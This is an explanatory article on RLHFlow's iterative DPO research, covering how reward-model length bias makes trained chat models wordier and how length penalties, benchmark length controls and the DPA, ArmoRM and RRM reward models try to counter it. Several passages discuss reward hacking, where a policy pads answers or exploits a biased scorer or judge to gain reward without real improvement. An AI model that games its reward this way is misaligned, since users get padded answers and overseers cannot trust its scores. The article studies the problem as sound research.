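# Wei Xiong and RLHFlow on response length and verbosity in iterative RLHF

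## What is iterative DPO, and how can it make answers longer?

Iterative direct preference optimization (iterative DPO) trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, another model scores them, and training makes answers like the best ones more probable and answers like the worst ones less so. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods for training chat models to give answers that people prefer, or that a model of people's judgements scores highly. Models usually write longer answers after RLHF, and repeated rounds can lengthen them further.

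Wei Xiong worked on iterative DPO as a doctoral student of Tong Zhang and Nan Jiang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His web page says he initiated and organises RLHFlow, an open-source project that publishes code, data and models for this kind of training. The membership page of Zhang's group now lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the project's main technical report, describes the whole procedure. It came out in May 2024 and later passed peer review on OpenReview for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The report has ten authors, from Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois. The core contributors, listed in random order, are Hanze Dong, Xiong, Bo Pang and Haoxiang Wang. According to the appendix, Xiong initiated the project and wrote the first iterative DPO code, Dong first showed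 that the algorithm could reach state-of-the-art results and delivered the reward model, Pang ran most of the final training, and Wang assembled the prompts.

### From preferences to a training loss

RLHF starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer alone. A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $a^w$ and a rejected answer $a^l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Under this assumption every answer $a$ has a reward $r(x,a)$, a number for its quality, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

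$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a^1) - r(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Dong and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then trained the network to give a high probability to the preferences in ten open datasets.

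Researchers call the language model in training the policy and write it $\pi(a|x)$, the probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from the SFT model $\pi_0$, which has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,a)] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

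Here $d_0$ is the distribution of prompts. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts, and the inner one over the policy's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient $\eta > 0$ sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

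The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(a|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes the SFT model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\eta)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible answers to compute that sum.

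DPO gets around the difficulty with some algebra. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \eta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \eta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and the $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss made up entirely of probabilities that the two language models can supply:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,a^w,a^l)} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(a^w) - s_\theta(a^l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(a) = \eta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}$$

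The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and the sum runs over all pairs in the data. The quantity $s_\theta(a)$ is the reward that the policy implies for an answer $a$, and it is positive when the policy makes that answer more probable than the SFT model does. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that the update is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

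### One round of the recipe

The original, offline form of DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that other models wrote. The policy soon moves away from those answers. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic in which the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ averaged more than $\exp(25)$ during training. A fixed dataset contains little information about answers that far from the initial policy, $\pi_0$.

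Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had already worked out the theory of a remedy, which is to gather fresh comparisons from the current policy as training goes on. The 2024 report turned it into a procedure that outsiders could repeat. One round runs like this:

1. Run DPO for two passes over all the pairs gathered so far, with $\eta = 0.1$ and the SFT model as $\pi_0$. At the very start there are no pairs, so the policy is simply the SFT model.
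2. Take 20,000 prompts and sample several answers to each, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and a lower value keeps the wording closer to what the model finds most probable.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. For each prompt, pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Discard the pair if the two are identical, and otherwise add it to the pool.

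Dong and colleagues ran three such rounds, using 60,000 prompts in total. They say the pair is the best and worst of eight answers, but mention 16 answers per prompt when describing how they generated the data.

The theory calls for pairs of answers that differ where the reward is most uncertain. Nobody has a formula for that uncertainty in a large language model, so pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers serves as a stand-in. The researchers chose a reward model that scores answers one at a time over one that compares them in pairs, partly because it takes less computation and partly because early experiments had already shown marked length bias. A single score is easy to reduce in proportion to an answer's length.

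Each round starts from the previous round's model, which halved the training time with no visible loss of performance. The reference $\pi_0$ in the loss stays the SFT model throughout. A recipe developed by Snorkel AI at about the same time used the previous round's policy as the reference instead. Xiong and colleagues object that this limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total, so the reward eventually dominates.

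### How a small preference for length grows

A reward model can easily learn from its data to give slightly higher scores to longer answers, whatever their quality. In UltraFeedback, the largest of the ten datasets, preferred answers average 280 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 211. Some of the longer answers surely won because they contained more useful information, but a model trained on these pairs can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality.

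Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good and the SFT model is equally likely to write either, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.05 higher solely because of its length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer has only a 51.2% chance of winning. But at $\eta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes the longer answer $\exp(0.05/0.1) = \exp(0.5)$, or about 1.65, times as often as the shorter one, a split of 62% to 38%. Dividing by a small $\eta$ magnifies every difference in reward, whether it comes from length or quality.

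Raising $\eta$ to 0.2 would lower the ratio in the example to about 1.28, but it would weaken the pull towards better answers in the same way. The KL penalty therefore limits the drift towards length without correcting its direction. Keeping the reference fixed also limits the drift. If each round used the previous policy as $\pi_0$, the ratios would multiply, and three full rounds of optimisation would bring the example to $\exp(1.5)$, about 4.5 to 1.

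The actual recipe departs from this ideal in ways that can strengthen the tilt. The DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers, so a winner that leads by 0.05 counts as much as one that leads by 5. If the longer answer of a pair always wins, the loss keeps falling as the policy's preference for it grows, and only the small number of training passes and the low learning rate limit this growth. Choosing the best and worst answers for each pair adds to the effect. If, again for illustration, score and length follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.1 among the answers to one prompt, the winner of two random answers would be longer than the loser by about 0.11 standard deviations of length on average, while the best of eight would be longer than the worst by about 0.28. This selection is attractive because it widens the gap in quality by the same factor.

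The policy then trains on pairs whose winners are on average a little longer, so it writes longer answers in the next round, and the same reward model ranks those. Fresh samples make the training pairs resemble what the policy now writes, but they add no new information about what people want. Dong and colleagues used a reward model because an open-source project could not afford continuous human labelling, and they conjecture that such a model generalises better than the policy whose answers it ranks. Even if that is right, an error in the reward model recurs in every round.

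In the idealised theory, with a fixed scorer and a fixed reference, the optimal policy is the same in every round, and iteration brings the trained policy closer to it. That optimal policy reflects the scorer's tendency to rate longer answers higher. The scorer may also become less reliable as training proceeds. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a curve adapted from earlier work on over-optimisation. The learned reward tracks the true reward while the policy is near its starting point, then diverges as the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

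Collecting new human labels in each round would address the error directly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this more expensive procedure, in which people judge the new policy's answers and developers retrain the reward model before training the policy again. In experiments on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the retrained reward models came closer to the true preferences, although the performance gains also diminished. The RLHFlow recipe did not include this retraining. Its scorer may not be the only cause of longer answers, since other researchers attribute part of the growth in length to the DPO loss itself.

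### Length bias, verbosity and reward hacking

Length bias, verbosity and reward hacking are different problems, though discussions of this subject often conflate them. A reward model, judge or loss has length bias if it favours the longer of two equally good answers. An answer is verbose if it is longer than its content requires. Reward hacking happens in training when a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model, without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats superfluous, pleasing but irrelevant words.

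An answer can be longer without any of these. In one case study from the 2024 report, the models are asked what gremolata is. The offline DPO model describes it in a single paragraph as an Italian garnish of parsley, garlic and lemon zest. The iteratively trained model gives a numbered list of ingredients with a remark on each, optional additions, and proportions. The proportions are new and useful, but the repeated remarks about bright, fresh flavours are closer to padding. Dong and colleagues present the case as an improvement and attribute much of their model's higher win rate to detail and formatting. Whether they are right depends on how biased the judge behind that win rate is towards longer answers.

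### How the benchmarks handle length

The two benchmarks that matter most here both use a language model as judge. In AlpacaEval-2, the tested model and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The win rate is easy to inflate with longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

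They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates how the model would have fared had its answers been as long as the baseline's. Under this measure, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment doesn't make the answers themselves any shorter, and it cannot fully distinguish padding from length that carries content.

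Arena-Hard, which the 2024 report calls Chat-Arena-Hard, consists of 500 difficult prompts that real users submitted to Chatbot Arena. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 and picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. The original benchmark did not control for length. Arena, the organisation behind it, named verbosity as a possible weakness but found that longer answers did not always score better. A system prompt that made GPT-3.5 Turbo "chatty" lengthened its answers but barely changed its win rate, while a request for thorough detail could raise the win rate.

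A later version of the benchmark, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), adjusted scores for answer length and for headers, bold type and lists. Before the adjustment, instructing Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. After the adjustment, it scored 39.8 with the instruction and 41.7 without it. Dong and colleagues tested their models on the unadjusted version, where a habit of giving more detail could by itself raise the score.

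## How much longer did answers get, and did a length penalty help?

The group's first figures on length come from a small experiment in the 2023 paper. Xiong and colleagues trained Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, an open model with three billion parameters, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with human preferences. In place of a human rater, they used UltraRM-13B, an open reward model, both to label the training pairs and to compute the "gold reward" by which they compared the finished models. The iterative method started from 25,000 ready-made pairs and could add up to 52,000 new ones over three rounds.

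Average answer length was 161 after the first round, 243 after the second and 263 after the third, in a unit the paper doesn't state. That is a rise of 63%, most of it in the second round. Some of the rise comes from training on more pairs, because the first-round model had seen far fewer than the later ones. Offline DPO, which trained on all 77,000 pairs at once, produced answers averaging 241, so three rounds made answers only about 9% longer than one round on the same number of pairs.

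The paper also gives answer lengths for RSO, which runs DPO on answers selected with a learned reward model, and for a multi-step version of RSO that Xiong and colleagues devised.

| Method | Average length | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 241 | 2.15 |
| RSO | 275 | 2.25 |
| Multi-step RSO | 240 | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 263 | 2.67 |

Length does not explain the ranking. RSO produced the longest answers but gained little, while multi-step RSO matched offline DPO in length and scored 0.44 higher. Still, Xiong and colleagues thought longer answers might account for part of the reward gain, since many preference models score wordy ones higher. They called reward hacking the fundamental issue of RLHF and suggested early stopping, replay and thorough validation as safeguards.

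Their gold reward, UltraRM-13B, could not reveal this kind of hacking, because any length it rewarded counted as an improvement. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, the iterative model beat offline DPO on 42, lost on 13 and tied on 45. This is better evidence of real progress, although GPT-4 is also biased towards longer answers.

A larger run started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, again with UltraRM-13B as the scorer. After three rounds, its AlpacaEval-2 win rate was 30.49%, but 24.17% after adjusting for length. Xiong and colleagues suspected that UltraRM favoured longer answers and left fixing this to later work.

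### How closely does reward follow length?

Dong and colleagues tested that suspicion the following year. They drew 2,000 prompts at random, had the SFT model write several answers to each (eight according to the text, 16 according to the figure caption), and scored them with UltraRM-13B and with their own reward model. For each prompt, they computed the Pearson correlation between reward and length. This correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation, averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own model.

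Both numbers look small. With eight answers, the correlation for a single prompt is mostly noise, but averaging over 2,000 prompts brings the margin of error down to about 0.02, so even 0.06 is distinguishable from zero. Pairing the best of eight answers with the worst also magnifies small correlations. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the expected gap in length between the two is about 2.85 standard deviations times the correlation:

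- At 0.06, the winner is longer than the loser by 0.17 standard deviations of length, and it is the longer of the two in about 55% of pairs.
- At 0.19, the gap is 0.54 standard deviations, and the winner is longer in about 65% of pairs.

The correlation alone doesn't show bias, since a longer answer may deserve its higher score. The average also doesn't show how much the correlation varies between prompts. The test covers only the SFT model's answers, and the policy writes different ones after a round or two of training. The comparison between the scorers is more informative, because both rated the same kind of answers. UltraRM-13B's higher correlation suggests a stronger bias toward length, unless it was better at recognising useful detail, which its weaker results on reward-model benchmarks make unlikely.

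Dong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training data. They name three datasets in their mixture whose preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones: OpenOrca (165 tokens against 261), Capybara (348 against 402) and UltraInteract (397 against 417). Preferred answers are also slightly shorter in a fourth, PKU-SafeRLHF (70 against 75). Together the four supply about a quarter of the roughly 849,000 pairs, and they only partly offset the longer preferred answers in the rest. When each dataset is weighted by its number of pairs, preferred answers in the full mixture are still about 35 tokens longer than rejected ones. The gap is about 59 tokens in HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback alone, which make up most of the older kind of mixture. The smaller gap in the full mixture is consistent with the explanation, but UltraRM-13B also starts from a different base model, Llama-2-13B,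 and nobody retrained one scorer on both mixtures to separate the two influences.

### A penalty of one point per thousand characters

Even with the less biased scorer, Dong and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were much longer than the SFT model's. They tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - \lambda\,|a|, \qquad \lambda = 0.001$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $|a|$ is the number of characters in the answer, so the penalty subtracts one point for every thousand characters.

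If one answer to a prompt has a reward of 3.0 and 2,800 characters, and another has a reward of 2.0 and 1,200 characters, the penalty subtracts 2.8 from the first and 1.2 from the second. That leaves 0.2 and 0.8, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The longer answer would have needed a lead of more than 1.6 points before the penalty to stay ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1.6-point lead corresponds to a predicted probability of about 83% that the longer answer is better.

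The penalty only affects which pairs are chosen for training. Dong and colleagues describe it as a way of filtering data. The scorer ranks the answers by $\tilde r$ instead of $\hat r$, which may change the winner or the loser. DPO then trains on the pair with its usual loss, so the policy learns brevity from the examples. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead builds a penalty into the training objective.

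A penalty of 0.001 per character can do far more than cancel the scorer's average tilt towards long answers, making the penalised score clearly favour short ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the answer lengths have a standard deviation of 500 characters. A correlation of 0.06 between reward and length then means that reward rises by 0.00012 per character, while the penalty subtracts about eight times as much. The penalised score would have a correlation of roughly −0.4 with length, and the best of eight answers would be about 570 characters shorter than the worst on average. If the standard deviation of the rewards were 2 instead, the correlation would still be about −0.19.

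### What the penalty changed

Dong and colleagues compared three models from the iterative recipe. Two used the team's own reward model, one with the length penalty and one without. The third used UltraRM-13B without the penalty. Average length is the average for answers on Arena-Hard.

| Measure | Own scorer, no penalty | Own scorer, with penalty | UltraRM-13B, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 656 | 382 | 745 |
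| AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled (%) | 37.2 | 41.9 | 20.7 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 29.1 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 80.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.6 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.2 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 64.3 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 60.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

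The length penalty made answers 42% shorter. The table does not give the unit, but it is very probably tokens. The gremolata answer is about 1,300 characters long, so an average of 656 characters would be implausibly short for Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. At roughly four characters per token, the penalty removed about 1,100 characters from the average answer.

With the length penalty, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.2% to 41.9%, a gain of 4.7 points. These figures, shown in the table, come from the peer-reviewed version of the report. An earlier version showed a gain of 6.8 points, from 31.3% to 38.1%, and the model card of the unpenalised model, *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R*, also gives 31.3%. The results differ because the researchers set up the judge differently. Dong and colleagues explain that scores from a GPT judge depend heavily on its configuration, and that the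 one used for the 37.2% figure agrees better with human evaluation. Under that configuration, the unpenalised model won 45.4% before the length adjustment. The table has no unadjusted figure for the penalised model, so it doesn't show whether the judge preferred the shorter answers without that adjustment.

Changes on the academic tests were small. The 1.9-point rise on HumanEval amounts to about three more of its 164 problems solved. The fall on GSM-8K is about 25 problems out of 1,319, which could be chance or could mean that the shorter solutions left out useful steps. MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests, so a tendency to write long answers matters little. The TruthfulQA score may have fallen or stayed the same. The table lists 62.2 for the unpenalised model, but the report's main table of academic results and the model card both list 60.4, the same as the penalised model's score.

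Salesforce released a penalised model as *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R*. A compressed repost, *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R-GGUF*, describes it as a concise version of the main model, trained with "a concise penalty". Users could therefore choose between the two styles, which was sensible because each model did better on some benchmarks.

### A biased judge or lost content?

The two measures give very different results for the penalised model. On Arena-Hard it scored 22.1, almost the same as the offline DPO baseline's 22.4, so by that measure the penalty cancelled the whole benefit of training in rounds. By the length-controlled measure, it was the best of the three models.

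Dong and colleagues take the Arena-Hard result as a sign that the benchmark needs its own correction for length. They point out that the UltraRM-trained model, which gave the longest answers, beat the penalised model there even though its length-controlled win rate was half as high. The explanation is plausible, since later tests found that asking a model for more detail could raise its Arena-Hard score. But length alone cannot explain the result, because the unpenalised model beat the UltraRM-trained one by 4.8 points with answers that were 12% shorter.

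Some of the drop in score may come from lost content. In another case study from the report, the models recommend exercises for beginners. The offline DPO model names ten, with a few words on each, and mentions squats and lunges twice. The iteratively trained model names eight, explains how to perform most of them, and suggests numbers of repetitions. Its answer is about 1,300 characters longer, nearly twice the length, and a beginner would probably find it more useful. The penalty would still deduct 1.3 points more from it than from the shorter answer. The penalty treats instructions and padding alike, and the policy must learn from the surviving pairs which to drop.

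A human comparison of the two models' answers could have settled which explanation matters more. Dong and colleagues used human evaluation on randomly chosen prompts when deciding which model to present, but they report no such comparison for the penalised model. They also mention that other settings reached 44.84 on length-controlled AlpacaEval-2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but with significantly worse results on academic benchmarks. Choices unrelated to the penalty could therefore shift these scores by as much as the penalty did, and the comparison used only one value of $\lambda$. Testing several values would have shown whether a milder penalty could remove much of the excess length without lowering the Arena-Hard score.

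### Did reward-model bias cause the growth?

Dong and colleagues suggest that bias in the reward model may have caused the longer answers, and write in their conclusion that iterative RLHF amplifies length bias further. But the comparison table omits the SFT model's answer length, so it does not show how much the answers grew, or whether 382 is still above the starting point. A plot in the appendix shows the model's performance by round, but not its answer length. The only lengths reported by round are the three from 2023, which are for a smaller model and a different scorer.

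The penalty's success does not identify the cause either. Choosing shorter winners would make answers shorter whether the original growth came from a biased scorer, from the DPO loss, or from a real demand for detail. The comparison with UltraRM-13B is more direct evidence, because training with UltraRM-13B, the scorer with the higher correlation, produced longer answers (745 against 656). Dong and colleagues also saw a lower training loss with UltraRM, which they took as a sign that its signal was more consistent and easier to learn. A bias toward length would be one such signal, though they do not say so. But the two scorers differed in more than their bias toward length. UltraRM-13B scored 62.4 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 86.4 for Dong and colleagues' own model, and they suspect that UltraRM-13B rewarded code with many useless comments.

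The two papers also describe the problem differently. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues discussed longer answers as a possible source of unearned reward and then turned immediately to reward hacking. In the 2024 report, "length bias" refers both to the reward model's preference for long answers and to the long answers that result, as in the claim that the penalty "effectively mitigated the length bias". The penalty shortened the answers but did not change the reward model, whose scores were still just as correlated with length. Testing whether that correlation drives the growth in length would require two reward models that differ only in how much their scores depend on length.

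## Can a reward model be built so that length does not raise the score?

In other papers from 2024, Xiong and various co-authors changed the reward model itself, either by scoring verbosity separately or by altering the comparisons it learns from.

### Letting the user weigh verbosity

In February 2024, three months before *RLHF Workflow*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, introduced Directional Preference Alignment (DPA). Xiong is one of the paper's three equal first authors. They argue that a single reward reflects an average user, whereas some people want a full explanation and others a short answer. DPA therefore keeps the scores for helpfulness and verbosity apart and combines them with weights that the user chooses:

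$$R(x,v,a) = v_1\, r_{\text{help}}(x,a) + v_2\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,a), \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$$

The scores run from 0 to 100. The reward model is built on the open model Mistral-7B. It learned to score verbosity from HelpSteer, a dataset of 37,000 answers that human annotators rated on five qualities, and helpfulness from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

Suppose a user chooses a weight of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. An answer rated 62 for helpfulness and 40 for verbosity scores 0.8 × 62 − 0.6 × 40 = 25.6. A longer answer rated 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity scores 56 − 36 = 20, so the shorter answer ranks higher despite being less helpful. With weights of 1 and 0, verbosity doesn't count and the longer answer ranks higher, 70 to 62. The shorter answer ranks higher whenever the weight against verbosity is more than 0.4 times the weight on helpfulness.

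During training, Wang and colleagues drew the weights at random from the arc between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), with every angle equally likely. They left out positive weights on verbosity because helpfulness and verbosity rise together, so a policy trained for helpfulness becomes wordier anyway.

They trained the policy, also a Mistral-7B model, by rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several answers and fine-tunes on it. For each prompt, they drew five pairs of weights and had the policy write 16 answers for each pair. They kept the highest-scoring answer and put the weights into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, to teach the policy to connect the weights with a style. They ran four rounds, each starting again from the SFT model and using the half of the prompts that the previous round had not used. The SFT model could not follow such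 weights, so another model, trained to produce answers with requested ratings, supplied the answers for the first round.

On 2,000 validation prompts, DPA achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than Zephyr-β, a DPO model trained from the same SFT model, and each round improved on the last. But the scores came from the reward model that had guided the training. On AlpacaEval-2, which GPT-4 Turbo judged, DPA was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate answers differently, so a policy can score well on one without scoring well on the other. GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward longer answers may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues used the win rate without the later adjustment for length.

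DPA lets users control verbosity, but its helpfulness score can still favour longer answers, and nothing offsets that when all the weight is on helpfulness (1, 0). Erdogan (2026) still used RLHFlow's DPA reward model to score results in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, which trained separate parameter updates for helpfulness and verbosity that a user can mix afterwards.

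### Subtracting verbosity from every score

ArmoRM, which followed in June 2024, replaces the user's weights with weights that depend on the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from the Bradley-Terry reward model of Dong and colleagues, froze its parameters, and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness, safety, code readability and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to give each rating a weight. For example, safety should get a large weight when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and a small one when it is about mathematics.

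The weights are never negative and add up to 1. This creates a problem, because most of the 19 ratings rise with verbosity. If $V$ is the verbosity score and $g_i$ the weight on objective $r_i$, then for any fixed set of weights

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i g_i r_i,\; V\Big) = \sum_i g_i\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, V)$$

If every covariance on the right is positive, their weighted sum is also positive. The gating network can give more weight to the less affected objectives, but it can't give verbosity the negative weight that would cancel the effect.

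Wang and colleagues therefore correct each objective before the weighting:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i V$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the correlation between $r_i'$ and $V$ is zero across UltraFeedback. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, so $\lambda_i$ has to come from a numerical search. With the more familiar Pearson correlation there is a formula. Zero correlation requires zero covariance, and

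$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i V,\; V) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, V) - \lambda_i \mathrm{Var}(V) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}$$

This is the slope of a regression line that predicts the objective from verbosity. Apart from a constant, the subtraction leaves the part of the rating that verbosity does not predict. For example, if the slope for helpfulness were 0.9, an answer that scored 0.2 higher than another on verbosity would have to score more than 0.18 higher on helpfulness to stay ahead on that objective after the subtraction.

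ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). But the two models differ in their training data, the 19 ratings and the gating network as well as the correction, and Wang and colleagues don't test the correction separately. They also don't train a policy against ArmoRM, so the benchmark doesn't show whether doing so would lead to shorter answers.

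### What the correction can miss

The correction removes a correlation with predicted verbosity ratings, not with the number of characters. HelpSteer's annotators rated verbosity from 0 to 4, and ArmoRM predicts the ratings they would have given. Two answers with the same predicted rating can differ in length, and the correction would leave any preference for the longer one in place.

Length and score can also be uncorrelated over a whole dataset but correlated among answers to the same prompt. The overall covariance is the average covariance among answers to the same prompt plus the covariance between the prompts' average lengths and average scores. If difficult prompts tend to get long answers with low scores, the second part is negative. It can cancel a positive first part, so the correction leaves a preference for longer answers within each prompt. If the second part is positive, the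 correction overshoots and favours shorter answers. Only the first part matters for iterative DPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. The gating network's weights also change with the prompt, which can bring back a correlation that is absent from each objective on its own.

The values of $\lambda_i$ also depend on the answers in UltraFeedback, which other models wrote. A policy in its third round of training writes differently, so the slope between its helpfulness and verbosity scores may differ.

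Finally, the correction treats the whole correlation as bias. Like the character penalty, it would deduct points for useful detail, such as the instructions in the exercise example, unless that detail raised the other ratings by more than its verbosity predicts.

There is little outside evidence on how length affects ArmoRM's scores. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models' internals, compared ArmoRM's scores for longer and shorter versions of answers. The average difference was only −0.02 standard deviations, but the test had just three pairs. Nadaf also looked for a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to verbosity, and found that moving along it barely changed the reward (its cosine with the reward direction was −0.052). That analysis used the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 objectives instead of its prompt-dependent weighting.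 Both results are consistent with a successful length correction, but neither is strong evidence for one.

Training a policy on ArmoRM's rankings would be a better test. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports significantly better performance when ArmoRM, rather than a weaker reward model, ranked the answers for training. But SimPO, a variant of DPO, also controls length through its loss, which divides an answer's log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. Without that division, the models produced long, repetitive text. Short answers from a SimPO model would therefore not show that ArmoRM's scores were free of length bias.

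### Balancing the training pairs

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, tackles the problem through the training data. Xiong worked on it as an intern at Google DeepMind. The paper distinguishes two reasons an answer might win a comparison. It may answer the prompt better, or it may have features that raters like whatever the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening. Ordinary training data can't separate these reasons, because both answers in a pair are always on topic. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always scoring the longer answer higher.

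Their remedy is to bring in answers to other prompts. For each original comparison, they borrow the two answers from each of two other comparisons, chosen at random. The six answers form 14 new pairs for the original prompt:

- In eight pairs, one answer is on topic and the other is not. The on-topic answer wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- In six pairs, both answers are off topic, and the label is a tie.

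In the first group, half of the on-topic answers are original winners and half are original losers, and the same is true of their opponents. Any difference in length between original winners and losers therefore cancels out on average, so the winner is the longer answer in about half of these pairs. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the 700,000 comparisons in RLHFlow's collection, which Liu and colleagues used.

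Most of the new pairs are easy, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding the original data gave 2.4 million examples. The preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, probably because the filter kept many pairs in which the ordinary model had wrongly scored a longer, off-topic answer higher.

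Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on this data no longer bases its preferences on features unrelated to the prompt. But none of the new pairs contains two on-topic answers, and in the original pairs the longer answer still wins about 60% of the time. A flexible network could therefore learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still reward it when both are on topic.

The results suggest this did not happen much. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model, and used each to rank answers for one round of DPO. They also trained a policy with ODIN, another group's reward model that gives length a separate score. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval-2.

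| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |

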